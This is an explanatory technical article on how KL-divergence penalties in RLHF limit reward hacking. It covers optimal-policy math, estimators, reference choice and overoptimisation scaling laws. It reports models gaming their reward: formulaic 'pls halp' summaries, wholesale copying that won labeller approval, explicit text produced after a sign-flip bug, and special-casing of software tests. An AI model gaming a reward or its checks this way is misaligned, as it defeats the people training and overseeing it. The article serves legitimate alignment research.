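# KL penalties against reward hacking in reinforcement learning from human feedback: what the distance does not measure

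## What the KL penalty is and what it is meant to prevent

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models to give responses that people prefer. The model writes responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores are an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself that learned by imitating human text. They measure this movement with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much two probability distributions differ. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, Lambert reports that most implementations still used this penalty as of 2026.

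The KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point, in the hope that it will not find bad responses that score well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, doubt that KL divergence is the right measure for this purpose.

### The three stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in this way, and in RLHF the policy is the language model being trained.

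Developers first train the model to imitate human text by predicting large amounts of it, and then, in most pipelines, to predict good examples of the task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used the task of summarising Reddit posts, with examples drawn from a set of 123,169 posts and summaries written by the people who had posted them. Imitation teaches a model a lot, but the training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the less usual of two synonyms, since both are departures from what the human wrote.

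The next stage brings in human judgement. Writing an ideal answer is slow and expensive, and people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset: to a question about who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the human preferred the second answer. From many such comparisons developers train a *reward model*, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that produces a single number. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

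P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. The labels behind these scores are noisy. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons and worked hard to ensure their quality, but their hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

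The last stage is optimisation. The policy starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model and writes responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. In the summarisation experiments, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation.

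### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

The *proxy reward* is the number that training pushes up. In RLHF it is the reward model's output; in other kinds of training it might be the result of a software test. The *true reward* is what the designers want, and it is not available during training. *Reward hacking* is getting a high proxy reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it.

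Stiennon and colleagues show sample summaries from a policy that they had optimised too hard against one of their reward models. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the summary opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", goes on to complain about negative effects on his fitness, and ends in swearing and a plea for help. The summaries of other posts, about a landlord who would not repair a fridge and a roommate who was pocketing rent, follow nearly the same pattern, including the misspellings and the closing "pls halp". Nobody would choose such summaries, but the policy had learned to use the same formula for every post because the reward model scored it highly.

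Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies to optimise an earlier version of their reward model to different degrees, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. This late stage of training, in which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls, is called *overoptimisation*.

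The reward model is trained on a limited number of comparisons, from what Stiennon and colleagues call a relatively narrow distribution of summaries. Its scores are meaningful for similar text but more or less arbitrary for text unlike anything in its training data. Some of those arbitrary scores are very high, and a search for high scores will tend to find them.

### KL distance and the objective

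The penalty is an attempt to keep the search away from such text. It compares the policy, π, with a *reference policy*, ρ, which is a frozen copy of the earlier model. For a prompt x and a response y, the KL divergence from policy to reference is

KL(π ‖ ρ) = average of [ log π(y|x) − log ρ(y|x) ], over responses y that π itself writes.

The KL divergence can be estimated by sampling many texts from the trained policy, dividing each text's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Developers compute it roughly this way because they can't sum over every possible text.

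Suppose the reference policy is a fair coin and training turns it into a coin that always lands heads. Heads is now twice as likely as it was under the reference, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the KL divergence from the reference is 0.69 *nats* (the unit for natural logarithms). For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is only 0.37 nats. Making a 1-in-100 choice certain gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, and making a 1-in-10,000 choice certain gives 9.2, just twice as much, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of the choice's rarity.

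KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because its value depends on the direction in which it is measured. It is 0.51 from the fair coin to the 90% coin, but 0.37 from the 90% coin to the fair coin. Practitioners still say "KL distance", which Lambert calls a colloquial usage. The direction matters in practice because the penalty is averaged over the trained policy's own outputs. It is large when the policy often writes what the reference hardly ever would, and small when the policy merely stops writing some of what the reference writes.

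Training then maximises

expected proxy reward − β × KL(π ‖ ρ),

where β, the *penalty strength*, sets the exchange rate between reward and distance. (The policy that maximises this has a known form, a reweighting of the reference policy by reward.) Some numbers from an early experiment give a feel for the rate. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, scaled their reward so that it had a standard deviation of 1 on the reference policy's own text, and for news summaries they set β to 0.1. At that rate, making a 1-in-100 choice certain costs 0.46 of a standard deviation, and the move pays whenever it raises the expected score by more than that.

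The KL penalty is based on how far the policy is from a fixed reference policy. It is easily confused with a safeguard inside the usual optimisation algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. That limit steadies training, but many small updates can still take the policy any distance from where it started.

### Where the penalty came from

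Control theorists studied this idea before large language models existed. In KL control, an agent maximises reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that had learned to generate sequences from data. One network composed melodies that tended to wander, so Jaques and colleagues added a reward based on rules of music theory and used a frozen copy of the original network as the prior policy. They did the same for strings that encode drug-like molecules. Earlier work had mostly trained networks by imitation first, then let reinforcement learning overwrite what they had learned. Jaques and colleagues thought this unwise because hand-written rewards often "cannot be fully trusted", and neither can the data alone. Their penalty let the reward and the data make up for each other's flaws.

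Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI extended the penalty to a pretrained language model, GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human comparisons. When they rewarded a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, it continued a sentence from a novel with "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They used the penalty to keep the output varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from "the range where r is valid", where r is the reward model. In their style tasks, where they had asked labellers to judge only style, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

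They also had trouble setting the penalty's strength, because runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances. For some experiments they therefore fixed a target distance and used a controller to adjust β, by at most 2% a step, until the policy settled there. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment. A distance of 10 nats is enough for the policy to always produce a continuation that the reference policy would write about once in 22,000 attempts.

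A year later Stiennon and colleagues gave only two purposes for the penalty, which were to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to what the reward model had seen in training. The second purpose explains why a reference model trained by imitation seemed a safe choice. Much of the text that people had compared came from that model or close relatives of it, so the reward model had been trained on text like the reference's, and developers could check its scores there against human choices. This argument concerns where the score is reliable and has little bearing on whether text near the reference is harmless. Others have proposed different justifications. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which remarks that the motivation for the penalty "is not widely understood", treats the whole procedure as Bayesian inference, a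 way of updating on evidence.

A bug in the work of Ziegler and colleagues shows that a model can stay close to natural language and still write text that people don't want. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. Labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after it had finished.

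The other episode is less lurid and perhaps more worrying. With the penalty working as intended, their summarising models learned to copy. In the Reddit summaries, 71% of sentences came whole from the source, and in the news summaries 98% did. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time. Copying has an advantage, since a copied sentence is usually true, and nothing in the text looked broken. But Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers could work quickly by looking mainly for copying, so the labels measured something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They had failed to detect this during training.

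### The objection

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, raise their objection in an appendix to their paper on MONA, a training method for preventing reward hacks that take several steps to carry out. The appendix reviews other remedies that developers already use, including keeping the policy near its starting point with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. They note that the starting policy often comes from what is effectively imitation learning, in which they include ordinary pretraining. They write that the distance from the starting policy is "not directly connected to any of" three things, and they add a complaint about strength.

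First, a KL distance does not measure how dangerous an action is. It is calculated from the probabilities that two models give the same text, and the formula does not include the text's effects in the world. The bug above is a crude example, in which the text was fluent but its content was awful.

They also name the difficulty of supervising the policy, which depends on what the *overseer* (the person, model or procedure that judges the policy's behaviour) can notice. The copied summaries were not gibberish, and human labellers accepted them.

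The KL divergence also does not measure how much the policy would surprise the people in charge, which is the surprise that matters for safety. This is the least obvious item, because a log-ratio of probabilities looks much like a measure of surprise, but the reference model's probabilities need not match those people's expectations.

One objection to the KL penalty is that the right strength, β, is hard to choose, especially if the overseer cannot detect reward hacking when it happens. If β is too low, the penalty does not prevent the hacking, and if it is too high, the policy stays so close to the imitation model that training improves it little. Stiennon and colleagues could see where their policies went wrong because labellers could tell a bad summary from a good one. Without judgements like these, an overseer would not see quality fall as the policy began to hack the reward.

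Farquhar and colleagues write "not directly connected" in the running text, but "unrelated to risk" in the table that summarises the appendix. The table also lists low-risk environments as the place where the method works. "Unrelated" is the much stronger claim, because two quantities can lack a direct connection and still rise and fall together, for instance if policies that drift a long way also tend to do harm. A reliable correlation of that kind would refute the table but not the running text. The passage has two sentences on the objection and includes no experiment to support either claim.

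## How the penalty shapes the trained model

For a given reward, reference policy and β, exactly one policy maximises the penalised objective, and a short formula gives it. Training may stop before it reaches that policy, but the formula shows where it is heading. Developers can also use the formula to estimate how much of a given hack would survive the penalty.

### The best policy under the penalty

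Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is the average of r(y) − β log[π(y)/ρ(y)] over the responses y that the policy writes. Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

objective = −β × average of log[ π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]

This would be a KL divergence from π to the quantity in round brackets, except that the bracketed values need not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

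π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The policy does not affect Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, the reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled to add up to 1. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls it the "reward-tilted reference". The last expression also gives any other policy's shortfall from the optimum, which is exactly β times its KL divergence from π* (*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, 2026).

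*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. The derivation shows that, at the optimum, r(y) − β log[π(y)/ρ(y)] has the same value for every response. If one response had a higher value than the rest, shifting probability towards it would raise the objective.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt in one of three ways. Response A is ordinary and has probability 0.90. Response B is better and has probability 0.099. Response C is a hack that the reward model badly overrates, and it has probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 1, 2 and 8, respectively.

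At β = 1, the formula multiplies 0.90 by e¹, 0.099 by e² and 0.001 by e⁸ (about 2,981). The products are 2.45, 0.73 and 2.98. Dividing each by their total, 6.16, gives the third row of the table.

| Policy | A | B | C | Average proxy reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.11 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 82% | 15% | 3.0% | 1.36 | 0.09 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 40% | 12% | 48% | 4.51 | 2.7 |
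| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.07% | 0.06% | 99.9% | 7.99 | 6.9 |

At β = 1, each response in the mixture scores 1.82 after the penalty. C has a reward of 8 but loses 6.18 because it is 484 times as likely as under the reference, while A has a reward of 1 and gains 0.82 because it has become less likely. Under the same objective, a policy that stays at the reference, and so has learned nothing, scores 1.11. That is almost the same as the 1.09 for a policy that always hacks by answering C, and both scores are lower than the mixture's.

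Suppose that C is worthless and that the scores of A and B are accurate. The average true reward is then 1.10 under the reference, 1.12 at β = 2, 0.63 at β = 1 and close to zero at β = 0.5. No β raises it above about 1.12. Without C, β = 0.5 would have been a good setting, because it would have raised the probability of B from 10% to 45%. The same β limits how far the policy can move towards either B or C, and in this example a β large enough to keep the policy away from C also prevents it from moving far towards B.

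### What the formula implies

A response that the reference never gives stays impossible, because zero times any number is zero. This offers little protection in a language model, because the network's final step gives every token, and therefore every possible text, a positive probability. Sampling sets a more practical limit, since training can reinforce only what the policy writes. Ziegler and colleagues used two million sampled responses per run. A hack with a probability of one in a billion would probably never appear in such a run, but one with a probability of one in a thousand would appear about two thousand times even if the policy never changed.

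Once training has found the hack, its rarity under the reference model does little to suppress it. The odds of C against A in the trained model are the reference odds, 1 to 900, times exp(7/β), where 7 is C's lead in reward. C therefore becomes more likely than A when β falls below 7 divided by the natural logarithm of 900, which is 1.03. Making C a thousand times rarer lowers this threshold only to 0.51, while doubling C's lead in reward doubles it.

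C's share also rises abruptly as β falls, from 9% at β = 1.5 to 84% at β = 0.8. A developer who tried β = 2 and then β = 1.5 would see the hack in at most 9% of responses, and might reasonably expect another small reduction to be safe.

Two papers disagree on how to describe policies like the one in the table's last row. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalised optimum gives every action a non-zero probability if the reference does, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude nearly the opposite. They argue that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so with a β of 0.001 the optimum is in effect a single response. Both statements are correct, but a user will rarely see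 an ordinary answer if its probability is 0.07%.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that two responses with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever β is. This counts in the penalty's favour, because a hack that earns the same reward as honest work does not become more likely relative to it, though it does not become less likely either. Suppose a reference policy passes a set of software tests by honest programming 1% of the time and by special-casing the tests 4% of the time, and every pass earns the same reward. As β falls, the policy passes more often, but 80% of its passes still come from special-casing.

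To preserve variety, GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good but rare responses until they are as likely as common ones. They identify good responses by their scores. On the software tests, their method would make honest programs as likely as cheats, but it would have done the same for the cheats if those had been rarer.

The penalty limits accuracy even when the reward is right. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when the reward is simply whether an answer is correct, the optimal policy under a KL penalty on the whole policy is never perfectly accurate. For a reference model that is right 10% of the time, the formula above gives an optimal policy that is right 45% of the time at β = 0.5 and 99.96% at β = 0.1, so the loss can be large or negligible.

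All of this describes the optimal policy, which training may not reach. In one experiment, where a known sentiment classifier supplied the reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them. After training on two million samples, their policies still earned clearly less reward than the optimum at the same KL distance, and longer training closed most of the gap. A policy may therefore look safe at a given β only because training stopped before it reached the optimum.

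### Choosing the reference policy

Every probability in the formula starts from ρ, so the choice of reference determines which behaviour the penalty discourages least. Lambert reports that developers most often use the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from good examples of the task, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. A reference that has only been pretrained spreads its probability more widely, so the penalty allows more solutions that nobody demonstrated, but also more kinds of bad text.

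Summarisation models trained by Ziegler and colleagues show how much the choice of starting model can matter. Those trained from a pretrained model copied sentences from the source text. When training started instead from a model that had first learned from human-written summaries, the share of copied sentences fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Accuracy also fell, because these models paraphrased badly. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, and the number of accurate ones fell from 26 to 11 on Reddit posts and from 29 to 20 on news. Labellers preferred the copying models 80% of the time on Reddit posts and 74% on news.

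Ziegler and colleagues also lowered the reference model's sampling temperature before measuring distance from it, to 0.7 for Reddit posts and 0.5 for news. A lower temperature makes likely tokens likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would square their probabilities and rescale them. C's probability under the reference would drop from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 820,000, and its share of the trained model's output at β = 1 would drop from 48% to 0.1%. B's share would be only 3%. Temperature is therefore part of the penalty, and in this example lowering it to 0.5 makes more difference than doubling β.

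A fixed reference eventually limits progress in a long training run, so some developers replace it from time to time with a copy of the current policy. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, credit these resets with keeping the penalty from reducing performance in ProRL, a method for prolonged training. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, also update the reference in stages. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, update it continuously, using a moving average of the policy's weights.

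Resetting the reference weakens the penalty. Training to the optimum, resetting the reference and training to the optimum again with the same β applies the factor exp(r/β) twice, which has the same effect as halving β. In the example, one round at β = 2 leaves C at 3%, a second raises it to 48%, and after four rounds it is at 99.9%. The KL distance the developer sees would understate this change because it is measured from the latest reference. After the second round, that distance is 1.0 nat, while the distance from the original is 2.7 nats. This matters less when the reward is trustworthy, as it largely is for checked mathematical answers. When hacking is a concern, it seems wise to keep the original reference and continue measuring the distance from it.

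### The direction of the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ ρ), is called *reverse KL*. *Forward KL*, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over what the reference ρ writes, so it also captures what the policy π has stopped writing. *ARMOR* (2026) found that policies trained under an ordinary reverse-KL penalty discarded valid ways of reasoning. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in models trained on checkable answers, which often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in several. The researchers think developers have neglected other divergences as a remedy.

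A forward-KL penalty has a different optimum. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives it:

π(y) = β ρ(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example this gives C a share of 71% at β = 2, where reverse KL gave it 3%. Holding C to 3% would take a β of about 7. The reason is that the reference almost never writes C, so an average over the reference's outputs hardly registers how likely C has become. It registers only what A and B have lost. The formula does keep more variety when the penalty is weak, since A retains 6% at β = 0.5 instead of 0.07%.

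Reverse KL guards better against a newly discovered hack, while forward KL guards better against forgetting. GX-Chen and colleagues warn that forward KL may not prevent forgetting either, because the optimum under a forward-KL penalty can also concentrate on one kind of response. *ARMOR* trains with reverse KL and monitors both, which takes little extra computation and would reveal a policy that is narrowing to fewer kinds of response without producing new ones.

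### Distance per token or per response

The KL distance over a whole response is the sum of the distances at each token, averaged over the texts that the policy writes. Developers report either this total or the distance per token, and the two are easy to confuse. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a target of 0.15 nats per token, which would come to 150 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

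An average per token can also hide a decisive choice. If a policy always takes a 1-in-100 option at the start of a 1,000-token response and then writes just as the reference would, the distance is 4.6 nats in total and 0.0046 per token. (There is some evidence, which belongs with the discussion of surprise, that the total matters more than the average.)

Whether the penalty applies to the whole response or to each token separately also affects training. Zhang and Ba compare the gradients, the directions in which each version pushes the model's weights. With the whole-response penalty, the push against a token depends on its own log-ratio, log(π/ρ), plus those of all later tokens. With the per-token penalty, it depends only on that token's log-ratio. Suppose a hack begins with an unremarkable first sentence and then needs very unusual text. Only the whole-response penalty discourages the first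 sentence because of the text that follows it. The formula for π* assumes the whole-response version.

Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend the per-token version for reasoning models, arguing that these models produce long responses and have reliable rewards. Combining it with the moving-average reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% to 53.9%. The argument is weaker when the policy might exploit the reward model, because the reward is then unreliable.

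### Estimating the distance and placing the penalty

Three ways of estimating the KL distance from samples are common. For a sampled response or token y they are

k1 = log(π(y)/ρ(y))

k2 = ½ (log(π(y)/ρ(y)))²

k3 = ρ(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/ρ(y)).

The next table gives their values for the optimum at β = 1, where the true distance is 2.69 nats.

| Sampled response | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
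| A | −0.82 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 6.18 | 19.11 | 5.18 |
| Average over the policy's responses | 2.69 | 9.38 | 2.69 |

As a measure of distance, k1 is right on average but noisy, and single samples can be negative. k3 is also right on average, never negative and usually less noisy. k2 is badly wrong by this standard. Liu and colleagues show that k3 is not necessarily the best penalty, nor k2 the worst, because training uses the estimator's gradient and not its value.

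The gradient depends on where developers put the penalty. They can subtract the KL estimate from each response's score and treat it as a fixed number, or they can add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and let the software differentiate it directly. A change in the policy affects the average distance by changing both the log-ratios and how often each response is sampled. Differentiating the estimator in the loss accounts only for the change in the log-ratios.

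k1 gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward, but in the loss its gradient averages to zero, so it does not act as a penalty. The reference model's probabilities don't depend on the weights being trained, so they drop out of the gradient, and the remaining term averages to zero because the policy's probabilities always add up to 1. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.5, the runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs without a penalty. k2 estimates the distance poorly but gives exactly the right gradient when it is in the loss.

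k3 in the loss is the version in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for training on checkable answers. For this version Liu and colleagues find that the push against a response is proportional to 1 − ρ/π, where the correct push is proportional to log(π/ρ). The two nearly agree while policy and reference are close. For response C at β = 1, the correct value is 6.18 and the GRPO value is 0.998. It can never exceed 1, however common the hack becomes.

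*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the gradient of k3 in the loss, which is that of a forward KL divergence at each token. If A, B and C were single tokens, switching from k1 in the reward to k3 in the loss while keeping β at 2 would raise the share of hacks at the optimum from 3% to 71%. Both versions are called a "KL penalty" and both estimators measure the same distance, so the name of the setting does not show the difference.

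Shah and colleagues also tested the combinations by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems with four values of β. k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β, and k1 in the loss made some runs unstable. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 16% on mathematics and 4% on science for the 8-billion-parameter model.

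Shah and colleagues tested a forward-KL penalty per token, whereas Zhang and Ba use estimators with the correct reverse-KL gradient at each token. These results therefore do not necessarily contradict Zhang and Ba, even though k1 in the reward penalises whole responses. Both papers use rewards that check final answers, and neither measures hacking. In Shah and colleagues' runs, a smaller β generally meant higher accuracy. For a reward model that the policy can exploit, the argument for k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss, is based on their gradients, which keep getting stronger as a rare response becomes common. Shah and colleagues list the settings that select k1 in the reward in three popular training libraries.

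In most large training runs, the policy has changed slightly since it generated the responses, so the estimates need reweighting to correct for the difference. Liu and colleagues report that implementations with the penalty in the loss commonly omit this step. Zhang and colleagues work out which weights each version needs.

### Fixed strength, adaptive strength or a budget

The formula depends on reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. At β = 1, either change would take C from 48% to 99.9%. A value of β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards have the same scale. Even with standardised rewards, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03 for Reddit posts, less than a third of their value for news. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT,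 reports the best results at 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ones at both 0 and 2. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adjusts the coefficient during training, because its reward comes from comparing two versions of another model and the scale varies from pair to pair in ways that can't be known in advance.

A fixed β is simple, and the policy moves only when the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. But nobody knows beforehand how far the policy will move, so Ziegler and colleagues sometimes used a controller that adjusted β to reach a target distance. Lambert traces the idea to the original proximal policy optimisation paper of 2017, which doubled or halved β to keep the distance near a target, and reports that practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, or to no penalty in many recipes for reasoning models.

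Controllers can also cause problems. The one that Ziegler and colleagues built raises β by 2% a step, so it needs 35 steps to double β, and a policy that has just found a hack may move far from the reference before β has risen enough to restrain it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which the policy strayed far from the reference, the penalty grew until it dominated the reward, and the reward began to fall midway through training. *Pixelis* uses a more elaborate controller that also responds to the accumulated error and its rate of change. It varies β between 0.001 and 100 to keep the distance between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token. A controller with a lower limit on the distance weakens the penalty when the policy is already staying close to the reference.

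A KL budget sets only an upper limit on the distance. The best policy within a budget has the same form as π*, with β set so that the distance equals the limit, so a budget of 2.7 nats in the example corresponds to β = 1. Unlike a fixed β, a budget gives the same result if someone rescales the rewards. Developers can also apply a budget after training. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) describes training with an adaptive β and discarding every run that ended more than 20 nats from the original model, because in the team's experience larger distances coincided with repetitive reward hacking.

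A KL budget limits how far the policy can move, and the reward determines the direction. Without C, a budget of 0.4 nats would be enough to raise B from 10% to 45%. With C available, the policy that earns the highest proxy reward within the same budget raises C to 10% and B only to 16%.

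## Choosing the strength when a trusted score is available

A β that suits one project can be far too weak or too strong for another, so developers usually choose it by trial. They train policies at several strengths, score samples from each with a measure they trust more than the proxy reward, and plot that score against KL distance. The score typically rises and then falls, and they keep the policy nearest the peak. The trusted score is usually too slow or expensive to train on, but comparing a dozen policies takes only a few thousand judgements.

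Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers for the trusted score. Their "pls halp" policy was about 250 nats from the reference. Its summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so the distance averaged more than 5 nats per token. A policy would be roughly that far from the reference if, at every token, it picked an option that the reference would choose less than 1% of the time.

### The gold-reward experiment

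Plotting these curves in detail takes more human labels than most researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a model. Their *gold reward*, the trusted score that stood in for the true reward, came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

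They optimised a policy with reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty, so that it could drift as far as training took it. They also used *best-of-n sampling*, which involves no training. The reference model generates n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward went on rising. Simple curves fit the gold reward well in terms of d, the square root of the KL distance. With the reference policy's average reward set to zero, they are

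best-of-n: R = d (α − β′ d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β′ log d)

The constants α and β′ come from fitting the data and differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write β′ as β, but it is unrelated to the penalty strength.) α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β′ sets how soon it starts to fall. β′ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy in both methods. So did α, except in reinforcement learning, where one value fit every proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller β′, so the gold reward peaked after more optimisation.

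Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted their later results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve for reinforcement learning has a known fault at very short distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

The formulas also give the cost of missing the peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β′ and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β′ − 1). Relative to the peak, the remaining gain depends only on how far off the distance is:

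| KL distance, as a multiple of the distance at the peak | ¼ | ½ | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain, best-of-n | 75% | 91% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Share of the peak gain, reinforcement learning | 85% | 95% | 100% | 92% | 61% |

The peak is broad, so a developer with a gold score does not need to find it exactly. Stopping at half the best distance loses 5% to 9% of the gain, and going to twice the best distance loses 8% to 17%, so it is better to stop early when unsure.

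Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to two kinds of error. The first is random noise in the proxy's scores, which sometimes leads it to pick a response because the noise raised that response's score. If the noise is independent of quality and both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of every point gained on the proxy is real improvement. This kind of noise slows the rise in true quality but never causes a decline. They think the decline comes mainly from the second kind, errors in scoring responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The KL penalty is supposed to limit these errors, but staying close to the reference does little about random noise.

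They also tried a 6-billion-parameter policy. It started from a better level and so had less to gain, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests that a distance budget found with a small policy may also suit a larger one. However, they compared only two sizes, and they warn that the curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which their GPT-3-series models were not.

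### The distance of best-of-n sampling

The usual formula for the KL distance of best-of-n sampling is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from replacing each response with its percentile u in the reference policy's ranking by proxy reward. For a single sample, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n samples, u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the log-ratio of the two densities is log n + (n − 1) log u. The average of log u for the best sample is −1/n, which gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 nats for ten samples and 5.9 for a thousand.

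The derivation assumes that no two samples tie. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the distance. For example, if the reference is a fair coin and heads earns the reward, best-of-n with n = 60,000 almost always chooses heads, which puts it 0.69 nats from the reference, while the formula gives 10. The formula is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that the n samples almost never include a repeat. That is usually true of long answers but not of one-word answers, for which Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the chosen response's probability under the reference. Mroueh (2024) proves the same bound under looser assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

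Best-of-n lets developers look for the peak without a training run, but the distance at which the peak appears does not carry over to reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed many more nats than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. Best-of-n distance grows only with the logarithm of n, whereas the distance in unpenalised reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. A budget taken from a best-of-n plot would therefore probably stop reinforcement learning too soon. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

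They conclude that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting either reward, and a well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while adding very little distance. Farquhar and colleagues raise a similar objection. The conclusion here comes from the experiment that did most to establish KL distance as the scale for plotting overoptimisation.

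### The penalty as early stopping

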